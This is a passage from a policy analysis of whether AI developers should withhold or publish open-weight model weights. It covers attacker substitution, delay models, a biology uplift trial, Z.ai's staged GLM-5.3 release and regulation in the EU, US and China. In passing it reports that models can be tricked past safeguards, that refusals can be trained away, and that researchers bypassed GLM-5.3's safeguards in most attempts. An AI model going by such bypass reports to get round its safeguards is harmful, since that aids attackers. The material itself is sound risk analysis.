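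A developer could avoid the problem by also setting a limit on total risk, measured from a fixed date. The developer would have to state the increase in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The argument for withholding

The case for withholding a model rests on four premises:

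1. The model would add to what attackers can already get.
2. Withholding it would delay those attackers.
3. Defenders would use the delay.
4. The delay would cost everyone else less than it saves.

Delaying a model's release has some value even if defenders make no progress in the meantime, because it postpones attacks. But once those attacks begin, they do the same damage each month as they would have without the delay.

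Critics of withholding argue that attackers already have something nearly as good. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, and people can sometimes trick closed models into helping. However, two models with similar overall scores can differ greatly at the task an attacker needs. Kimi K3 didn't take full control through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3, published a month later, stole files through Firefox. The tests were different, but a criminal who already had K3 probably gained something from GLM-5.3.

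Withholding a model may barely delay the attackers who worry governments most. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists their other options: stealing the weights, distilling a model that a company sells as a service, buying access through intermediaries, or using a comparable foreign release. Most criminals have fewer options, so withholding can still delay them.

Suppose 100 hostile groups want to use a new model. Twenty already have an equivalent, and half of the other 80 lack the chips, money or skill to run the new one. Withholding the model therefore delays 40 groups. An analyst who compared the release with a world without AI would count 60, because the 20 groups with an equivalent could run the new model too.

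The figure of 40 holds only if nobody else runs the model for the groups that can't run it themselves. When Epoch AI paid providers to run GLM-5.3 for its attacks on browsers, none refused. If providers were as willing to serve these groups, withholding the model could delay all 80.

The number of groups is also a poor measure of the damage. Suppose the 20 well-equipped groups each cause losses of $50 million a year, and each of the 40 would cause $2 million a year with the new model. Withholding the model for six months would prevent $40 million in losses, but the 20 would still cause $500 million in that time.

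Withholding a model can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get it, but defenders' use of that time in 2026 was mixed. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of Firefox flaws, but the maintainers of other open-source projects were known to have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Supporters of withholding can reply that this is a reason to pay for repairs and give more defenders access, not to give attackers the model sooner. The reply is fair, but it supports a delay with more funding and wider access than most software projects had in 2026.

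Withholding the model can also cause losses that offset the $40 million saved in the example. If it stopped 10,000 small companies from finding flaws that would cost them $5,000 each on average, they would lose $50 million, and the delay would do more harm than good. Hugging Face's staff, who needed a model on their own machines to investigate a break-in, would also have lost out if nobody had published one.

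The main argument for withholding a model is that a developer should wait while the danger is unclear, because it can still release the model later but cannot undo a release. This is a good reason to test a model for some weeks first, but a weaker reason to withhold it indefinitely, since excluded users lose more with every month of delay.

Developers are also poor judges of this balance. Commey points out that a company selling access to a closed model profits from withholding the weights whether or not this makes anyone safer. A company that publishes weights gains users and attention, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

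### Describing the attacker

The 100 groups in the example differ in more than their supply of models. The six attributes that Zhang uses to describe an attacker each have four or five levels. The money scale, for instance, runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million, with levels based partly on what past terrorist and criminal operations cost. Zhang gives two worked examples:

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
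|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Trained in microbiology | Knows the basic concepts |
| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Purchased hacking tools, rented computers |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

A researcher and a criminal group might both count as "moderately capable", but a new model would help them in different ways. The researcher already knows the biology and might want help with planning, so a test with untrained volunteers would reveal little about the danger of giving the researcher that help. The criminal group needs a model to supply knowledge about its targets.

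The group could afford the computing for an attack like Epoch AI's on Firefox, but would struggle to prepare one in a week. Withholding the model might therefore matter less to the group than whether somebody shares the software to run the attack.

Few developers describe potential attackers in specific terms. Zhang examined the safety policies that twelve leading developers had published by April 2026. Magic, an American start-up, describes an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor", and several policies don't describe an attacker at all. MiniMax and DeepSeek, which publish weights and so can't correct a misjudgement later, have largely not made such disclosures.

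### A mathematical model of the delay

Commey models the argument with three groups of people. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, who are scattered across many organisations, also look for substitutes, often with less money.

The time a group needs to find an adequate substitute is random. If its rate of finding one is λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to the group is q, then publishing it immediately adds, on average,

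q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do at time t. After one year, with q set to 1 for everyone, the formula gives:

| Group | Chance of having no substitute after a year | Average gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 |

Commey's main result follows from the first two rows: if sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model gives those attackers an advantage in access. This doesn't prove that developers should publish, because opportunists get almost all their access from a release, as the third row shows. Release can also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. With a usefulness of 5 for attackers and 1 for defenders, attackers gain more from release (0.68 against 0.61)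 even when they find substitutes four times as fast.

To compare policies, Commey adds up their effects over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, H is the yearly harm, and I is a one-time loss, such as losing any chance to recall the weights. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight. The harm depends on opportunistic misuse and on how far attackers' abilities exceed defenders', and large gaps count disproportionately.

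In a simpler version, where harm rises in proportion to the gap, the case for publishing gets stronger the faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a withheld model. If they find them fast enough, publishing may be better than withholding. But if opportunists would do enough damage with a published model, withholding is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

### Giving defenders a head start

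Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders before everyone else. This protects people only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of that is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. With λ at 0.95, the formula gives:

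| Length of head start | Defenders need 4.8 months on average | Defenders need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 10% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |

Slow defenders with a year's head start do worse than fast ones with three months. A developer that wants its delay to reduce risk should therefore help defenders work faster as well as give them more time. If attackers needed only three months on average to find a substitute, the slow defenders would have at most a one in nine chance of finishing first, however long the head start.

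### What the model can't settle

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent.

These percentages depend on ranges that Commey chose for illustration, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Keeping the model closed ranks first in 7.7 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Benefits to ordinary users affect the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

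The model also assumes that each group's search for a substitute is independent of the others'. In 2026, the most likely substitute for a withheld model was another developer's open release, which became available to attackers and defenders on the same day. When the substitute is an open release, the two groups' waiting times should be closer, and withholding should give attackers less of an advantage.

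Two other assumptions matter for rare disasters. Commey fixes the discount rate, ρ, at 0.35 per year, so harm two years away counts for about half as much as harm today. The analyst also has to supply the size of a catastrophic loss as an input. Nobody has measured most of the other quantities either, including how long attackers and small defenders take to find substitutes.

### When several developers can release

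Withholding a model delays attackers only until another developer releases an equally capable one. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and about 32 days later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was better at writing exploits. If Moonshot had withheld K3, attackers who wanted a model to write exploits would have waited about a month at most.

But if all developers reason this way, together they can do more damage than any of them expects. Suppose four companies will finish equally capable models at the start of January, February, March and December. If only the January company withholds its model, attackers wait one month. If only the February company does, they don't wait at all, because the January model is already public. So each company can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, even though attackers would wait eleven months if the first three all withheld their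 models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, if developers count their competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Withholding a model may also delay attackers for longer than the gap before the next company's planned release, because competitors can learn from each release when they build their next model. Suppose the February and March companies would each need two more months without the January model to learn from. If the January company withholds its model, attackers then have to wait until April, a delay of three months instead of one.

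It is uncertain how much releases speed up competitors. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 18 days after the K3 weights appeared and built it on an earlier Z.ai model, so K3's weights probably contributed little. The effect could be larger over a year, as it may have been after DeepSeek explained how it trained R1.

### Why biology may be different

Defending people against a biological attack is slower than fixing a software flaw, which a browser maker can do for millions of users within days. Bengio and colleagues list defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, isolating patients, and stockpiling vaccines and antibiotics. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

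Delaying a model's release by four months helps defenders less in biology than in software, because they can't build a national stockpile in that time. But they also lose less from the delay, because a hospital can't use an open-weight model to find and repair its patients' weaknesses the way a software company can repair its code. Vaccine researchers would benefit from a capable model, though many could use a closed one with approved access. The case for withholding in biology is therefore mainly a case for waiting years, until defences exist, which is hard if another developer will publish an equal model within months.

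All of this matters only if AI models help people to make biological weapons, and the best-known experiment on the question found little effect.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

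The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Among people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, but this difference could have been due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

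This was surprising because models already did well on written tests. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Some of the difficulty was practical, because cell culture depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye, which a video may teach better than text. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

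Novices gain much more from AI models when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Together, the two experiments suggest that in 2025 the models could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill.

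### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one.

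The models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every human expert on its written biology tests. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so the best downloadable models of late 2026 are well ahead of most of those in the trial. Beginners may also have become better at using them.

Open-weight models also refuse less often. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how 52 models responded to requests for dangerous biological information. The most cautious model refused almost every request, the least cautious refused fewer than 10 per cent, and no open-weight model came close to the most cautious. This difference matters less than it seems, because an attacker can train refusals away and closed models also give out such information. In the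 computer-based study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. OpenAI's biology test of gpt-oss is no more current than the laboratory trial, since both date from the same summer.

The participants also differed from the people in some of the most worrying cases. Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher, for example, already has laboratory skills and would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality, by providing a working laboratory and materials and letting participants practise the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate the worst case.

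Even a modest effect could matter because an outbreak can be very costly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the 2025 trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance were one in 1,000 and an outbreak cost $10 trillion, doubling the chance would add $10 billion a year in expected losses. The 2025 trial found nothing close to a fivefold effect.

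A more useful trial would give people with some laboratory training a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, and compare them with similar people using the best model that was already public. It would also need many more participants, or easier tasks, so that enough people completed the tasks to detect any difference between the groups.

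## Rules and release practices

As of December 2026, developers still largely decided for themselves whether to publish a model's weights and on what terms. Z.ai, for example, chose to publish GLM-5.3 in stages. The model nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and gave it first to selected security partners, who tested it in controlled settings. In a launch post quoted on traeai, the company acknowledged that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks" and promised full access in two weeks. Baptista and Chen report that it also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. noze reports that Z.ai uploaded the weights on August 25, three days early, while ifeng reports that the company announced the upload on August 28.

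Z.ai added three protections: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. The other two, and the trusted access programme, run on Z.ai's own service, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models, and neither has planned an end date for this requirement, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out.

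The delay gave Z.ai's partners a little time to find and fix flaws. Under Commey's formula for a head start, with the same illustrative rates as before, defenders who need 4.8 months on average have about a 9 per cent chance of finishing in two weeks, before attackers have the model or a substitute. For defenders who need two years, the chance is about 2 per cent. A partner could realistically have scanned one important product and shipped a few urgent repairs.

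The tests could also have shown that the model was too dangerous to publish, but only if Z.ai had decided what result would stop the release. In its model card, Z.ai acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and lists scores on 16 benchmarks, but it gives no results from the safety tests and no level of risk at which it would have withheld the weights. Z.ai had also promised a publication date before its partners finished testing, so a partner that found a serious problem on day 13 would have had to persuade the company to break a public promise.

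Still, Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. The delay was a change in practice, but it served more to give notice of the release than to test whether the model should be released.

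Z.ai kept one form of control over GLM-5.3 after publishing it. The model's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, but adds that a company selling access to the model must pass a security review if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

The $10 billion threshold is 500 times the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, so it affects companies like Amazon and Microsoft but hardly any specialist hosts. An attacker would probably prefer a small host that does little to check its customers, and the review doesn't cover such hosts.

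### A framework for open releases

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a procedure that any developer could use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt an earlier framework that assumed developers could monitor users and withdraw a model. They limit the new one to open-weight models whose riskier abilities approach or match those of the best models. It has six stages:

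1. **Identification:** list how publication could lead to misuse or accidents.
2. **Thresholds:** decide how much risk is too much.
3. **Analysis:** test the model, including versions an attacker could make, and compare it with what is already available.
4. **Evaluation:** put the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Mitigation:** reduce the risk, mostly before release, for example by filtering the training data.
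6. **Governance:** assign responsibility, publish documentation, and involve the companies that host or modify the model.

A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb, given where people will use it, who might misuse it, and what it can do after modification. Because anyone can run and alter published weights, Tse and colleagues treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also point out that one professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and post the result, giving ordinary users an ability they couldn't have produced themselves.

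| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, admits only vetted users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and re-evaluates |

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release but don't say which zone it was in. If it started in yellow, something should have changed before Z.ai released the weights to everyone. For example, tests might have shown less risk than the company feared, or defenders might have fixed enough flaws. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64 per cent of attempts, so a green rating would have to mean that the model was acceptably safe without those safeguards.

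The framework sets no numerical limits of its own. Its red lines come from the earlier framework, and it relies on developers to make a "holistic judgment" of the four factors, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. Society's ability to withstand harm is especially hard to judge. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model may be safe enough for one society and too dangerous for another, but a developer that publishes weights makes them available to both. The developer would have to consider hospitals with unpatched scanners as well as people whose browsers update every week.

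One of the more useful rules is that developers should retest a model whenever they materially change its training or how they release it. For example, further training alone made GLM-5.3 score more than twice as high as its predecessor at developing exploits.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of some open models. Under Article 53 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

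The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which matter most for security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models, and the Act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights.

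The threshold is based on computing power, a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens of text. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion and would need about 42 trillion tokens, yet it is much better than K3 at writing exploits. These estimates exclude the computing used in later training. Outsiders can't calculate the full amount for K3 because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used.

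Developers that make money from a model may lose the exemption. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the Act as disqualifying any open-source product that its developer monetises. That condition comes from recital 103, not Article 53. Recitals are part of the Act's introductory text, which guides how courts read the law but isn't binding in itself. Z.ai and Moonshot could be affected because both sell access to models that they also give away. Their licences may disqualify them anyway, because large hosts need approval to sell the models.

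### When a rule persuades a developer to open its model

An exemption gives developers a reason to be more open, but the benefit may be too small to affect their decision. Qiu and colleagues study this with an economic model of two companies, a developer that owns a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the AI model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes improvements cheaper for the specialist, but the developer loses fees and has to pay for documentation and safety work.

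A regulator sets a minimum level of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for falling short of it. The penalty could be the cost of the paperwork that an exempt developer avoids. The developer is indifferent between complying and staying almost completely closed when

p = θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁].

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it, δ is the developer's share of the revenue, ε is the developer's gain in reputation from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. If the penalty is smaller, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed. A model with five times the performance needs a penalty about five times as large, because its developer has more to lose by opening it.

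For a weak model, the right penalty can leave both companies better off. It leads the developer to open the model partway, and the specialist then improves it enough to increase the revenue they share. The developer wouldn't do this without the rule, because the rule also gives it a larger share of that revenue. For a strong model, a rule that works helps the specialist at the developer's expense. If the minimum is too high for the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and both companies lose money. If the minimum and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

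This suggests that the EU's exemption does little to encourage developers to open their most powerful models. The developer of a model with systemic risk has the same duties whether the model is open or closed, so publishing the weights does not help it avoid a penalty. The exemption could make a difference for smaller models that earn little in fees.

Qiu and colleagues leave out competition between developers and assume that openness is generally good, so their results don't show how much openness a regulator should want. A rule meant to reduce misuse would make publication more expensive, for example by requiring tests. A $5 million test would add 1 per cent to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but could exceed a university laboratory's entire budget. That is a good reason to require such tests only for the most capable models, as Tse and colleagues propose.

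### American reviews and voluntary commitments

The American government has encouraged open models but has built its safety arrangements mostly around closed ones. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the government's strategy, lists support for open-source AI among the strategy's policies.

An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Fortune (2026), developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days if it is closed, state-of-the-art and a national-security risk. A person familiar with an official briefing told Fortune that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The system appeared to exclude open-weight models, but Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials were considering adding them.

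The public can't check any of this against the framework itself. Fortune reported in August that the administration did not plan to publish it, and on September 9 a coalition was still asking the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Reviewing only closed models makes little sense for security, because the government has other ways to act on a closed model after release. SCMP reports that in June Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a government export-control directive. Nobody could suspend access to every copy of GLM-5.3, so a review before publication would be far more valuable. CAISI already has experience testing open-weight models, including GLM-5.2. But developers can decline a voluntary review, and a Chinese company may not want to give American security officials its best model a month early.

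President Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves". Several of the six, including Meta and Nvidia, publish weights. Better internal oversight might improve their decisions about what to release, but Z.ai and Moonshot did not sign.

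### China's position

China's president has endorsed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher quoted by The Next Web, says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse.

According to Tse and colleagues, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses its safety framework to ask developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses does little to stop a criminal who already has the weights.

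China could still affect the supply of open-weight models more than any other government, because most of the largest ones come from companies under its authority. If it adopted export controls that stopped Z.ai and Moonshot from releasing new models, attackers and defenders elsewhere would lose their best source of them.

### The industry letter and the warnings against open release

In the United States, companies have lobbied on both sides. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter supporting open weights that 25 companies had signed, including Microsoft, Palantir and IBM (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). By August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 200 signatories. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined, but Anthropic had not.

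Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, hosting providers such as Together AI sell access, and DoorDash uses them to save money. According to Tom's Hardware, all the model developers among the first 25 signatories had already published weights. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since they publish small models and keep their best ones closed.

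The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their data. The savings businesses have reported support much of this argument, but it has no bearing on how dangerous a model is. On security, the signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find problems a single company would miss. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is good evidence that defenders need such models.

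The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weaker. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, but nobody can find a hidden behaviour just by reading billions of weights. A corrected model also doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but the harm from an open-weight model may appear only after it is too late to withdraw it.

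On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. His warning is consistent with OpenAI's support for the letter, because a company can favour open weights in general and object to one dangerous release. Anthropic used to object to open weights mainly over intellectual property, according to The Next Web, but now gives safety as its main concern.

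OpenAI and Anthropic both lose customers to free models, so they benefit when people see those models as dangerous. Their warnings still have some support. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell access to models, used GLM-5.3 to steal files through Firefox. But no public evidence of a major attack using the model emerged in the 14 weeks after its release, so Brockman's prediction of a significant acceleration remained unproven. The evidence supports testing the strongest models before publication much better than it supports banning open weights altogether.

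### What restrictions could reach

Barring Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure would reduce the dependence that the House chairmen warned about and protect important systems from any backdoors the models' developers had planted. It wouldn't stop attackers, who can download the models whether or not agencies use them. Contractors would also have to know which models their suppliers used. Cursor's customers at first did not know this.

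A broader ban would be harder to enforce. By September 2, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and GLM-5.3-Flash about 441,000 times, according to noze. One person may account for several downloads, but copies had spread beyond any one country's control. An American ban could stop law-abiding companies from using the models without affecting a ransomware gang abroad.

The government would have more power over companies that sell access. The Commerce Department can block transactions with entities from "foreign adversary" countries when it considers them a national security risk, under a little-used power that Interconnected calls the ICTS rule. This power applies more clearly to a paid hosting agreement, like the ones Moonshot requires for Kimi K3, than to a free download. Developers could therefore make their models harder to restrict by charging nothing, but they would then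 have less money to train new ones.

Controls on chips affect future models more than existing ones. Export restrictions make it harder for Chinese developers to obtain training hardware, and controls on remote access extend this to chips they rent abroad. Both could lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time. But Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, and noze reports that it also runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to let other companies host their models.

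Limiting distillation could slow developers that train on the outputs of closed models. Closed providers can find and block accounts that send huge numbers of similar requests, although a determined developer could spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through intermediaries. The signatories of the industry letter object to broad restrictions because companies also use distillation for ordinary purposes, such as making small, cheap versions of their own models. They accept targeted measures against unlawful copying. Such measures would be easier to justify if outsiders knew how much distillation contributed to models like GLM-5.3, but the extent of its contribution is disputed.

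Hosting providers are the most promising place to restrict misuse of models that are already public. Tse and colleagues suggest that hosts and download sites check who their customers are and monitor how they use the models. In the earlier example of 100 hostile groups, 40 would gain from a new model but couldn't run it themselves. If every host refused to serve them, they would get nothing from its publication, though some would look for a host in a country without such rules. Another 40 have their own machines and would be unaffected.

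Strict monitoring could also block the security researchers who need these models most. A host could reduce that problem by approving verified defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI's experience suggests that monitoring could be improved, since none of the providers it paid to run GLM-5.3 interrupted its attacks on Firefox and Chrome. A provider might reasonably ask for proof of identity before allowing a customer to work on an exploit for two days.

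Public funding for domestic open models would address dependence on foreign ones by supporting an alternative. The signatories ask American policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. A good American open model would let a company like Airbnb replace Qwen without having to pay for a closed one. It would not reduce misuse alone, because attackers could download it too. But a government that pays for part of the training could require the developer to test a version with its refusals removed, publish the results, and agree before testing on which findings would stop the release.
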